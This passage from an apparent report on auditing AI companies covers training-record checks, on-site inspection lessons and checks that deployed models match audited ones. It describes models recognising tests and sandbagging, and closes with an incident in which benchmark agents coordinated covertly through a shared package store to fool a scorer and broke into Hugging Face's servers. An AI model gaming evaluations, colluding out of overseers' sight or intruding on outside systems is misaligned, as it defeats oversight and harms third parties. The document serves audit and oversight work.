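Depth of model access is also only part of what an auditor needs. Goyal and colleagues report that the taxonomy in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and colleagues, 2026) also covers information about training data and safety, and the time allowed for the evaluation. The sandbagging game shows why it helps to consider access, information and time separately. The auditors could eventually train the models, which is deep access, but they had 240 person-hours in total and no information about how the models were made. With an honest list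 of fine-tuning jobs, they would have known which models to suspect.

### When a model contradicts the records

An auditor can test a training record by checking the finished model for something it shouldn't contain if the record is true. Suppose a company's data manifest lists nothing published after June 2025. The auditor turns off the model's web search and asks it 20 questions about later events, each with four possible answers. A model that only guessed would get about five right, with about a 0.1% chance of getting 12 or more. If the model gets 14 right, the manifest probably doesn't cover everything the model learned from.

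The auditor should first put the same questions to a model released before June 2025, in case the answers are easy to predict. A high score may also have an honest explanation. For instance, the manifest may cover only pretraining, and the later facts may have come from example answers that contractors wrote during post-training. The auditor can therefore use the result to start an event-to-record test and ask which job trained the model on these facts. The company's published cutoff date is too crude for this purpose because, as Cen and Alur point out, a single date may hide large differences across tasks in how recent a model's knowledge is.

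Hidden behaviour can contradict a record in the same way. If a model consistently favours one country and none of the declared datasets would explain it, the auditor has reason to look for an undeclared fine-tuning job. Unlike the memorisation tests on checkpoints, this check doesn't require the training text.

A clean result is much weaker evidence. If the model answers only five questions correctly, the company may still have used later data that didn't mention those events, or too little later data for the model to remember them. It may also have trained the model to hide what it learned, as Sheshadri and colleagues did.

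A search that finds no hidden behaviour is only weak evidence that there is none, according to a rough calculation from the AuditBench success rates. If the initial probability of hidden behaviour is 10% and the search never raises false alarms, a clean result from the best tool should lower that probability to about 4.5%, while one from ordinary chat alone should lower it only to about 6.7%.

Cen and Alur explain this asymmetry by treating an audit as a statistical test. The auditor starts from a presumption and looks for enough evidence to reject it. Failing to reject the presumption doesn't confirm it. If the auditor presumes that a company complied with the rules, the company therefore has a reason to withhold evidence, because the auditor may then have too little to reject that presumption.

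New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law requires "statistically significant" results but doesn't specify whether the auditor should start by presuming that the tool is fair. An employer benefits from releasing as little data as possible if the auditor presumes fairness, but has to provide evidence if the auditor presumes the tool is unfair. An auditor who takes the second approach to training records would treat a claim as unsupported until the company produced the logs, however well the finished model performed in tests.

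### Models that recognise tests

Tests of a model are also less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. Taylor and colleagues cite research showing that frontier models can recognise evaluations, behave differently during them, and imitate less capable systems.

An auditor needs many more tests to catch misbehaviour if the model can recognise tests and behaves well in them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks of a certain kind. If it behaved the same way in tests, 59 test tasks would give the auditor a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. If it recognised 90% of tests and behaved well in all of those, it would misbehave in only 0.5% of tests, and the auditor would need about 600 for the same chance. If it recognised every test, no number of tests would be enough.

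Test awareness mainly weakens clean results. If the model does misbehave during a test, the auditor still has an example to investigate.

An auditor can respond in several ways, though none is fully reliable. The auditor can copy test tasks from real work so that they are harder to recognise as tests. If the company allows it, the auditor can also train the model on a correct example, which may bring out a hidden ability, as it did in the sandbagging game. Taylor and colleagues caution that their password-locked models may have been easier to unlock than a model that hides its abilities without having been deliberately trained to.

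Earlier checkpoints may help too. The AuditBench models often admitted to their hidden behaviours before they were trained not to. If a company keeps a checkpoint from before the last stage of post-training, the auditor can put the same questions to that checkpoint and the finished model and compare their answers.

Logs of real use are valuable even to an auditor with complete access to the model, because they record what it did when nobody was testing it. If the model can recognise tests, a sample of 300 transcripts from internal use could reveal more than thousands of test prompts. But those transcripts need the same checks as the company's other logs.

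## Observing the work on site and in real time

The checks described so far use a training run's logs, its checkpoints and the finished model. An auditor who is present during the work can also see unrecorded practices. Suppose a company requires two engineers to approve any change to a live training run, and the log shows two approvals for every change. An auditor sitting with the team might notice that the second engineer approves changes without opening them, or that both engineers use the same account.

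An auditor who is present can also ask questions as they come up, and the company has less time to prepare a false account. Financial auditors, nuclear inspectors and drug regulators have all had to work out how much these advantages matter.

### McKesson and Robbins

McKesson & Robbins was an American drug company that reported assets of more than $87 million for 1937. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in a December 1940 report, reprinted in its *Accounting Series Releases* (1968), that about $19 million of those assets had never existed. These were mainly $10 million of inventory and $9 million that customers supposedly owed, all from an invented trade in crude drugs. The company's president, a convicted fraudster living under a false name, ran the scheme with his three brothers.

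The paperwork was in good order. According to a letter from the American Institute of Accountants (1939) to its members, the auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., compared the stock lists with the company's running inventory record, the prices with purchase invoices and trade journals, and the customers' debts with invoices and shipping notices. The 1937 audit took 21,000 hours. According to the SEC, about 97% of the auditors' time went to parts of the company without fraud, leaving about 630 hours for the two units that contained it.

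Nobody inspected the invented stock, so this case shows only what observation could have revealed. Before 1935 the company claimed to keep the crude drugs at its plant in Bridgeport, Connecticut, where a visit to the storeroom could have shown that they weren't there. The SEC concluded that the auditors should have discovered the fraud by inspecting stock and writing directly to customers. It thought that checking every transaction instead of a sample would only have meant checking more forged documents. It also criticised the auditors for not questioning the employees who had counted the stock.

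The auditing profession had already changed its rules in 1939. Under the *Statements on Auditing Procedure*, an auditor can watch how staff count the stock, ask questions, and require test counts on the spot. The SEC commended the profession for making physical contact with the stock a normal part of an audit, along with confirming debts with customers.

### Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research center twice a year. They saw the facilities Iraq had declared, chiefly two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992) recounts in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these took up little more than a quarter of the site. After the war, the UN Security Council authorised the agency to inspect suspected sites as well. According to the Washington Institute,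 a think tank, inspectors found nuclear activities at thirty sites, although Iraq had declared only one. Iraq also admitted to having nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium it had never reported.

At a site called Tarmiya, the first team saw an electrical supply that didn't fit Iraq's claim that the site made transformers. Experts from the Manhattan Project studied the team's photographs of the buildings, and inspectors later confirmed that Tarmiya was a uranium enrichment plant.

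The second team learned how much difference advance notice makes. It went to a military camp where Iraq had taken some of the enrichment equipment, but guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The team then arrived at another camp without warning. Guards there also refused entry, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through a rear exit. Two colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment, some of it uncovered. Iraq declared its enrichment programme within days.

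The inspectors needed more than presence on site to achieve this. Thorne writes that the first team found no positive evidence of what had happened in the suspected areas, and that someone had scattered debris to cover the traces. Governments then supplied reconnaissance photographs and other intelligence that showed the inspectors where to look. The Security Council was also threatening stronger sanctions. An AI auditor has no comparable intelligence or threat of sanctions to rely on.

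An IAEA article later described the old system's mistake as failing to look for activities that a state was trying to hide. In 1997 the agency adopted the Model Additional Protocol, which requires states that accept it to declare more of their nuclear work and open more places to inspectors. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains that inspectors must give at least 24 hours' notice before visiting a location outside declared sites. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021), inspectors who are already at a site for certain inspections need to give only two hours' notice to see another part of it.

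### Remote reviews of drug factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to rely on records when the COVID-19 pandemic stopped most of its factory inspections in March 2020. *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the GAO, counts nearly 600 remote record reviews in fiscal year 2021 that gathered information the FDA would normally collect on site. The FDA carried out only 365 inspections that year.

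The records were useful. Eglovitch (2022), in *FDA official discusses benefits, challenges of remote inspections*, reports that an FDA manager said remote assessments had found "significantly deficient" manufacturing. But working through records was awkward. Three of the ten current and former investigators GAO interviewed said factories had sent the wrong documents, and a misunderstanding that an inspector could clear up in person might take several rounds of email.

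The FDA also tried live video, but only nine times in three years. Connections were often poor, and factory staff controlled the camera, so investigators saw only what staff showed them. The agency can take action if a factory stops an inspector from photographing equipment on site, but it had no such power if staff refused to point the camera at that equipment.

Inspectors on site have found things that documents could easily omit. After contaminated eye drops caused infections, vision loss and deaths, an inspection found that the factory had failed to follow procedures for preventing contamination, which a copy of those procedures would not have revealed. During a trial of unannounced visits in India, the FDA found that one factory had gone out of business.

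All ten investigators preferred inspections to remote assessments except in limited circumstances, such as a drug application from a factory with a good record. But ten people are a small sample, and none of these figures compares how many violations the two methods find at the same factories. The share of inspections with the most serious result rose from 13% in 2019 to 30% in 2021, but more of the 2021 inspections were at factories already under suspicion.

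The FDA changed its policy afterwards. It now uses remote reviews to choose factories for inspection, investigate particular problems and support decisions on drug applications, but doesn't plan to use them routinely in place of regular inspections. It is also giving less notice of inspections. Foreign factories in the trial's comparison group get at least eight weeks, while those in the unannounced group get at most 72 hours and sometimes less than an hour. According to the FDA, 47% of its India office's inspections were unannounced in fiscal year 2025, compared with 87% so far in 2026. For its China office, the share rose from 19% to 61%.

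### What an auditor could watch at an AI company

Embedded evaluators are the closest thing AI companies have to on-site inspectors. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic's evaluators would be able to observe training and talk to staff. Companies publish little about such work, so they may have tried more than is publicly known.

| Practice | What it could reveal | What it would miss | Closest known arrangement in late 2026 |
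|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor present when a run starts | The code, data and chips in use at the start | Later changes; runs that nobody announces | Anthropic's plan to let embedded evaluators observe training |
| Release that waits for the auditor's check | Whether the required tests and reviews came first | Uses that the company doesn't count as a release | Outside tests before release, with no known power to stop it |
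| Short-notice visit | What the clusters are doing before anyone prepares | Work that staff stop before the auditor gets in | Proposals for data-center inspections |
| Resident inspectors | Habits, informal decisions and unusual activity | Sites and systems they cannot enter | METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI |
| Live read-only feed | New log entries before anyone can edit them | Work that the company keeps out of the feed | Proposals for continuous monitoring |

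#### Attending a launch

Before a training run starts, the company would tell the auditor which code, data, settings and chips it plans to use. When the engineer starts the job, the auditor would note the commit identifier, hash the configuration file, and check how many chips the job received. If the run uses reinforcement learning, the auditor would also read the first few inputs to each grader, and so would notice within minutes of the launch if an error had exposed the model's reasoning to every grader. The auditor would also have an independent record of the job to check against the company's scheduler log later.

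An auditor who observes one launch sees only the start of the run. At Meta's failure rate, a run on 16,000 chips would stop about nine times a day, and someone could change the code or data at any restart. The launch software should send the auditor a new hash of the code and settings at each restart, so that the auditor can ask about any change.

#### Holding a release

The FDA can inspect a factory before it approves a new drug, which gives the manufacturer a reason to cooperate. GAO notes that the FDA used voluntary video evaluations only when the factory stood to gain from taking part, as with drug applications. A similar rule for AI would bar a company from releasing a model until an auditor confirmed that the required tests and reviews were complete. OpenAI's safety reviews before each stage of deployment are an internal version of this.

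Under such a rule, a delay would also push back the release instead of shortening the evaluation. If the release of OpenAI's Astra model had depended on SecureBio's full five-day evaluation, OpenAI would have had to postpone the release by a day, instead of SecureBio losing that day.

The hold should also apply to use by employees. The auditor should only have to confirm a fixed list of facts by a deadline, because an auditor who also had to decide whether the model was safe enough to release would face much stronger commercial pressure.

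#### Arriving at short notice

Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit data centers, count the chips, and install cameras to check that none leave. They think this could be done immediately if governments can agree on access.

Visits aimed at finding undeclared training need much shorter notice than nuclear inspections, because an engineer can stop a training job in seconds, while Iraq needed a convoy to move its nuclear equipment. Stopping a job still leaves traces, since the chips' power use falls and the last checkpoint stays in storage until someone deletes it. The auditor should therefore ask for power readings from the hours before and after giving notice, and the contract's ban on deleting records should cover checkpoints too.

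The auditor also has to arrive at the right time. Suppose an undeclared job runs for 10 days of a 90-day period. A visit on a random day has an 11% chance of coinciding with it, and 12 such visits raise the chance of at least one coinciding to 76%. If each visit covers only one of the company's four clusters, chosen at random, that chance falls to 29%.

#### Staying on site

Evaluators who stay for months, as Apollo's team will at OpenAI, can learn what a normal week looks like, so they are more likely to notice when a team stops using its usual cluster or an approval meeting stops taking place. Employees also have more chances to mention something they would not put in writing. But embedded evaluators work under voluntary agreements and lack the continuing right to inspect that a resident inspector would have.

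Finding enough on-site inspectors could be difficult. The FDA has investigators based in India and China, but GAO found that four of the seven positions in India and seven of the nine in China were vacant in June 2024. Long postings also encourage inspectors to see things as their hosts do. Rotating them would reduce this risk, but each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems.

#### Receiving a live feed

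With a live feed, the company's systems would send each new scheduler entry, configuration hash and power reading to a server that the auditor controls. The auditor would have read-only access, so it could not interfere with the training. If someone at the company later edited an entry, the auditor's copy would still have the original.

Brundage and colleagues want major changes, such as a new release or a serious incident, to trigger a fresh review. A live feed could supply the alerts for this and data for the continuous automated checks they propose.

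The auditor can test the feed by asking an engineer to start a harmless job under a name chosen on the spot. If the job doesn't appear within a minute or so, something is wrong. If it does appear, the feed includes ordinary jobs, but the company could still be filtering out particular users or machines.

### The limits of observation

Observers depend on the host to let them in, and an escort can decide which rooms they see and which engineer answers their questions. Even observers who can choose any room can't inspect a site the auditor has never heard of, such as a rented cluster abroad. Finding such a site requires evidence from outside the company, as does compute accounting.

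Refusals are informative, however. When guards in Iraq kept inspectors out, the inspectors had good reason to watch the rear exit. An AI auditor should record every refusal and the length of every delay. The auditor can then report them, but under a voluntary agreement usually can't do much more. Auditors may also give way too easily. When Price, Waterhouse talked to the president of McKesson & Robbins about writing to the company's customers, he asked them not to, and they agreed.

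There are also far more events than observers. The FDA carried out 1,065 inspections in fiscal year 2023, while 4,743 factories were subject to inspection in January 2024. At that rate, the average factory would wait about four and a half years between visits. Unannounced visits make the shortage worse, because the FDA's trial of them sends two investigators each time for safety, while one person used to do most inspections alone.

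An AI company could have the same problem with launches. Suppose it starts 1,000 jobs a month and an auditor needs two hours to attend each launch. Six auditors who each work 150 hours a month and spend a fifth of their time on launches could attend 90 a month. If ten of the 1,000 launches broke the rules, a random choice of 90 would have about a 61% chance of including at least one. The auditors would do better to attend the launches of the largest runs and those with new graders, and choose the rest at random.

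People also behave differently when someone is watching. The FDA says that giving foreign factories weeks of notice undermined its inspections, although it still found serious deficiencies there more than twice as often as at American factories. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of notice, but it does show that inspectors can find many problems even when factories have had time to prepare. Staff at an AI company could follow every approval rule during a three-day visit and return to their shortcuts afterwards. They would find it harder to follow every rule for months, which is a reason to prefer resident inspectors or a permanent feed.

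An auditor in an AI company's office mostly sees screens that display the company's own records, whereas a nuclear inspector can measure uranium and a drug inspector can watch someone clean a machine. If an engineer opens a dashboard that lists six running jobs, the auditor has directly observed only what the dashboard listed at that moment. If the company kept a seventh job out of the database, it wouldn't appear on the dashboard either. The auditor can observe some things more directly by counting chips and following cables in the data center, reading a power meter the auditor installed, or watching how people make decisions.

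### Combining several weak views

One reply to these objections is that each check can be incomplete, because a company hiding a job has to hide it from all of them. If four independent checks each have a 30% chance of exposing a hidden job, the chance that at least one does is 76%. With six, it is 88%. Even successful concealment would cost the company money and involve more people, any of whom might talk.

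The Iraqi case supports this argument. Iraq stripped buildings, buried equipment in the desert and moved it by convoy. But it could not control the reconnaissance photographs or the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya, and moving so much heavy equipment created new evidence.

At McKesson & Robbins, by contrast, many checks failed together. The auditors saw a sales contract, a guarantee, a credit report, bank statements, invoices and shipping notices, which all supported one another. They also received letters from five Canadian suppliers confirming the stock, mailed directly to the auditors' offices. The American Institute of Accountants told its members that all of these documents appeared to have been false or forged. The SEC found that one of the president's brothers ran the sham firms' offices, mailing addresses and bank accounts. The evidence appeared to come from many organisations, but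 the same few people had produced it all.

Checks on an AI company can fail together if they rely on the same source. A live feed, a dashboard, a monthly export and a summary for the board may all come from one job database. If the company keeps a job out of that database, all four will miss it, and the chance of detection is zero instead of the 76% that four independent checks would give at 30% each. If one of the four uses the electricity supplier's bill instead, it still has a 30% chance of detecting the job. Interviews can depend on the database too, since an engineer who looks at the dashboard before answering provides no independent evidence.

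To find these connections before relying on the combined result, the auditor should ask which system supplies each view's data and who can change it. With the company's agreement, an engineer can then change a test job's chip count in the main database while the auditor watches the other views. Any views that change with it should count as one. If the feed, the dashboard and the export all change, the auditor would learn more from the electricity bill or an unannounced count of the chips than from another report drawn from the same database.

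## Checking that the deployed system is the audited one

An auditor may test a model thoroughly before release and still know little about the system people use a month later. In April 2026 Anthropic investigated complaints that Claude Code, its programming assistant, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some conversations, and added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Its API was unaffected, so an auditor who queried the models through it would have found nothing wrong.

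### What can differ

| Part of the system | How it can differ from what the auditor tested |
|---|---|
| Weights | The service runs an older, smaller or further-trained model |
| Numerical precision | The company stores the weights with fewer digits to save money (*quantisation*) |
| System prompt | A new instruction changes how the model answers or what it refuses |
| Safety filters | The company switches a filter off for some customers or makes it less strict |
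| Tools | The live system can run code or search the web, and the tested one couldn't |
| Routing | Some requests go to another model or a badly configured server |
| Default settings | The model reasons for less time unless users change the setting |

The company can change any of these after the audit. Different groups of users may also have different versions at the same time.

Internal deployment is harder to check because outsiders can't query it. Employees may use a model that the company hasn't released, or a released model without its filters. To test these systems, the auditor needs an employee's account and a list of every internal service with its model, filters and permissions. Results from the public product don't carry over to internal systems, or vice versa. Anthropic had trouble reproducing the Claude Code bug partly because of an experiment that ran only on its internal servers.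 It has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

### Comparing the answers

If the auditor can query the live service, the basic check is to send the same prompts to it and to the audited model. Language models generate text partly at random, so even two copies of one model can give different answers to the same prompt. The auditor therefore has to test whether the two sets of answers could come from the same probability distribution.

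Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced a way to do this. For each pair of answers to a prompt, their test counts the positions at which the two texts match. It then compares how well answers match within each set and between the sets:

difference = average match within set A + average match within set B − 2 × average match between A and B

Suppose answers match in 12 positions on average within each set but only 9 between the sets. The difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. To see whether 6 is unusually large, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two sets and recalculate the difference. The auditor flags the service if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference that large, which makes the false-alarm rate about 5%.

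In simulations with 250 answers from each side, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as quantisation and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text). Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had published.

Later studies found the test less reliable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test's detection rate for quantised versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate Gao and colleagues used in their simulations. It also reports that honest providers' serving software can differ enough to cause false results. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes taking only one answer per prompt from the service and ranking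 it among many answers from the reference model. This uses fewer queries, but the auditor still has to know how an honest provider would run the model.

#### Allowing for honest differences

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate honest differences in settings from the use of another model. Their method needs the audited model's weights but only the text of the service's answers. The auditor runs each answer through the audited model and measures how improbable its words are, a quantity called surprisal:

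score = (surprisal of the answer − surprisal the model expects) ÷ expected spread

If the expected surprisal is 40 with a spread of 5, an answer with a surprisal of 58 scores 3.6. Providers can also change how random a model's answers are through a setting called temperature, which shifts all the scores. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the scores center on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. The alarm threshold comes from running the audited model under 16 to 19 plausible honest configurations.

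A simplified example shows how the number of queries matters. Suppose the service answers 10% of requests with a cheaper model. If 1% of the audited model's answers and 25% of the cheaper model's answers score above 3, then 200 requests to an honest service should give two high scores on average, while 200 to the dishonest service should give 6.8. The last column shows what Mei and colleagues measured when an earlier release of a model with 27 billion weights answered 10% of the requests:

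| Requests | Flag the service if high scores exceed | False-alarm rate in the example | Detection rate in the example | Measured detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 1.8% | 44% | 41% |
| 200 | 5 | 1.6% | 68% | 69% |
| 400 | 8 | 2.1% | 93% | 93% |

If the service swapped the model on only 1% of requests, a test of 400 requests in the same example would raise the alarm just 6% of the time.

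Mei and colleagues also tested their method on 26 services they classed as honest, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each. At 200 requests and 10% substitution, the detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type. When they adapted the two older tests to allow for the same honest settings, neither detected any of the main substitutes. Mei and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, so it needs independent confirmation.

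The method also misses some changes. When answers were long, it detected one substitute, the earlier release as served by its developer, in at most 7% of tests. This was true even with 400 requests, a quarter of which went to the substitute. Services that stored each weight in only 4 bits also passed nearly every test on short answers. A service that openly added its own system prompt, however, raised the alarm in 79% to 99% of tests. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask the company what changed, but doesn't prove that it swapped the model.

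An auditor of a closed model usually can't take the weights away to calculate the scores. The contract can instead require the company to keep the audited checkpoint running with its audited settings on an isolated server until the finding expires.

### Monitoring for later changes

An auditor who can't keep a reference copy can save the service's answers on the day of the audit and compare them with later answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) does this using few tokens, with prompts for which the model's two most likely first words are almost tied. If "yes" and "no" are tied, the model may answer "yes" half the time. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then always gives the same answer.

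Chauvin and colleagues' monitor sends five such prompts three times each. If two answers to each prompt are equally likely, an unchanged model would give the same answer all three times to a given prompt in a quarter of checks, but to all five prompts in one check in 1,024. In experiments with small models, the method detected a single fine-tuning update with an AUROC of 0.87. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider's public log confirmed that it had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

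Some services also return probabilities for each word, which makes monitoring even cheaper. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, estimated that checking such a service every hour for a year would cost $0.14. But only 23% of the services they could reach on a large marketplace provided these probabilities.

Neither monitor shows what changed or whether it matters for safety. New hardware can trigger an alert, while a change to a filter that acts only on dangerous requests would go undetected because it wouldn't affect the answers to harmless test prompts. The monitors are mainly useful for deciding when to repeat more demanding tests.

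### A fault that a developer's own checks missed

Developers can also miss changes in their own systems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work across servers made this more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, a month after the fault began, and finished rolling out the fix two weeks later.

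Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and initial releases to small groups missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults had different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run evaluations continuously on its live systems.

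An outside auditor could also have missed it. At the initial rate of 0.8%, there was a 20% chance that none of 200 independent requests would reach a wrong server. But the requests might not have been independent, because once a user's request went to a wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. An auditor who sent all 200 in one session might have reached only good servers or only bad ones. It is therefore better to spread tests over many sessions, accounts and days, and to test each platform separately, since misrouting never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service.

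### Verifying recorded answers

If the company cooperates, the auditor can check individual answers from the production log. The log must record the full input, including the system prompt, and the answer, settings and random seed. The auditor then runs the audited model on the same input with the same settings and seed. Apart from small rounding differences, it should choose the same words. Token-DiFR, which Chauvin and colleagues describe briefly in their 2026 paper, compares answers with a trusted reference in this way.

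Re-running logged answers on a reference model can be much more sensitive than comparing distributions. If a re-run always revealed a swapped model, the usual random sample of 300 would probably be enough to catch swaps in 1% of logged answers. But the auditor can sample only logged answers, and must confirm from the hash of the weights that the reference model is the audited checkpoint. A matching re-run also doesn't show whether a filter examined the answer before the user received it.

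Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to re-run anything. According to Chauvin et al. (2025), zkLLM takes several minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, which is too slow for a public service. Another method, TOPLOC, adds far less computation because it records compact hashes, but it also needs the company's cooperation.

### Attested serving and public registers

With *attested serving*, each server provides an attestation of its software and weights, and the user's device checks it before sending a request. Asad and Grunseid's measurements suggest that this doesn't have to slow inference much. Petrie and colleagues propose also encrypting the weights so that only approved chips can decrypt them. Those chips would run the model only with its required safeguards in place. This would prevent breaches, not just reveal them, but the hardware doesn't exist yet.

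An attestation is of little use to a user who doesn't know which software hash to expect. A company can solve this by keeping a public, tamper-evident log of the hash of every software image it releases. Apple does this for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some of its devices' AI requests. It also publishes the software images for researchers to inspect, and its devices won't send data to a server whose software isn't in the log. This prevents the company from giving one user a special version without listing it publicly.

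In an AI audit, the auditor would include the audited version's hash in the finding, and anyone could see when the company switched to another version. However, the image may read some settings only after it starts. If one of those settings turns off a filter for a particular customer, the approved image will have the same hash whether the filter is on or off. The auditor has to read the code to find such settings and ask for the attestation to cover them.

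| Method | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | The service behaves differently from the audited model on the test prompts | Rare swaps; similar models; services for other customers |
| Monitoring for changes | Something changed after the first measurement | What changed, and whether the first version was the audited one |
| Re-running logged answers | The audited model could have produced those answers | Unlogged requests; filters that act outside the model |
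| Attested serving | A particular server loaded the approved software and weights | Servers without attestation; settings loaded later |
| Public register | Which versions the company has declared | Versions in use on servers whose attestations nobody checks |

### Safeguards that should always be on

Suppose a company says that a filter for biological weapons checks every request to its public model. Before testing the claim, the auditor should ask whether "every request" includes those from large business customers, those from vetted researchers and those made through other companies' clouds. An undisclosed exemption for any of these would make the claim false.

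The configuration history is the best place to start. It should show every value of each filter setting, when each change took effect, who made it, and which customers it covered. The auditor should search the whole history rather than sample it. If three of 2,000 business customers had the filter off, a random sample of 100 customers would have a 14% chance of including at least one of them, while a search for every "off" setting would find all three.

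The settings show what engineers intended, but a filter can be on and still not work. For instance, it may crash while the serving software lets requests through unchecked. The auditor therefore also needs production logs that record the filter's decision on each request. If the filter failed for six hours in a 90-day period with steady traffic, a random sample of 300 requests would have about a 57% chance of including one from those hours. A sample of one request from each of the 2,160 hours would be certain to include several. The auditor doesn't need to read private conversations, because the check uses only the time, the software version and the filter's decision.

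Unannounced requests from the auditor test the whole system and can reveal faults that the logs don't record. If the auditor sent one at a random moment in every three-hour period, or 720 over 90 days, at least one would fall within any six-hour failure that affected all users. The requests would probably miss a failure that affected only one customer, unless the auditor could send them through that customer's account.

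Each test should be a request that the filter ought to block but that would be harmless to answer. The model might refuse it even with the filter off, so the auditor should later ask for the log entry and check that the filter made the decision. This also tests whether the log is complete, since the auditor knows which test requests it should contain. The contract has to permit these tests, or the company's misuse team may close the accounts used for them.

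The company also shouldn't be able to recognise the tests. It could identify auditors by their accounts, payment cards or repeated prompts, and apply stricter filters to their requests. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests in a similar way. Software in its diesel cars detected an official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. The cars passed in the laboratory, but when researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road in 2013, two Volkswagen models produced many times the permitted nitrogen oxides. US regulators accused Volkswagen of cheating in 2015, and it admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Auditors of an AI system can make their tests harder to detect by using ordinary accounts and prompts adapted from real use.

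### When a finding expires

A finding about behaviour should expire as soon as the company changes a part of the system it depends on. A refusal rate measured on Monday doesn't describe the service if the system prompt changes on Tuesday, even slightly. Anthropic saw no decline in weeks of testing before it added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Findings about the past last longer. A new system prompt doesn't affect whether a training run used a banned dataset, but if the company deploys new weights, the finding no longer covers the deployed model's whole training history.

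The continuous checks that Brundage and colleagues propose could detect such changes automatically if the audit report listed hashes of the weights, system prompt, filters and settings. If the report also marked which findings depend on each component, a changed hash would suspend only those findings until the auditor repeated the relevant tests. The company could avoid a suspension by giving the auditor the new version to test before its release.

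Each finding also needs an expiry date, in case a change goes unnoticed. In their 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes while monitoring 189 services, or 0.86 per service per year. At that rate, a service has about a 19% chance of changing within 90 days. The eight changes in the 2026 study give a rate of about 2.4 per service per year, which would raise the chance to 45%. Most of these services hosted open models, which have less reason to change than a developer's own product. Claude Code had three damaging changes in 43 days, so a 90-day limit would be too long for findings about its behaviour unless someone was monitoring its configuration.

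## Investigating from transcripts: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and many of the agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, many of them about fooling the benchmark's automatic scorer. On 11 July hundreds of agents began attacking Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked, and about 700 eventually took part. They got into its servers, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

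Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in unusual detail how they obtained, checked and read the records. The incident was over before they arrived, so nearly all their conclusions rest on a copy of the message board and on transcripts, the logs of each agent's reasoning and actions.

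### What the agreement allowed

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions on 29 July. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour.

OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the package store on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. The investigators were not asked to confirm the 26 June claim. They saw only one transcript from before the store was wiped on 6 July, so in practice their evidence covered about seven of the 18 days. They relied on OpenAI's assurance that no critical step was missing from the days before the wipe.

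The dates also left out related events that OpenAI described at the Black Hat security conference. Its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The investigators couldn't query the research model. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to ask the company for each dataset.

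The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who helped explain how the company had put the datasets together. Several also said that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May, which was evidence of a wider pattern that the seven questions didn't cover.

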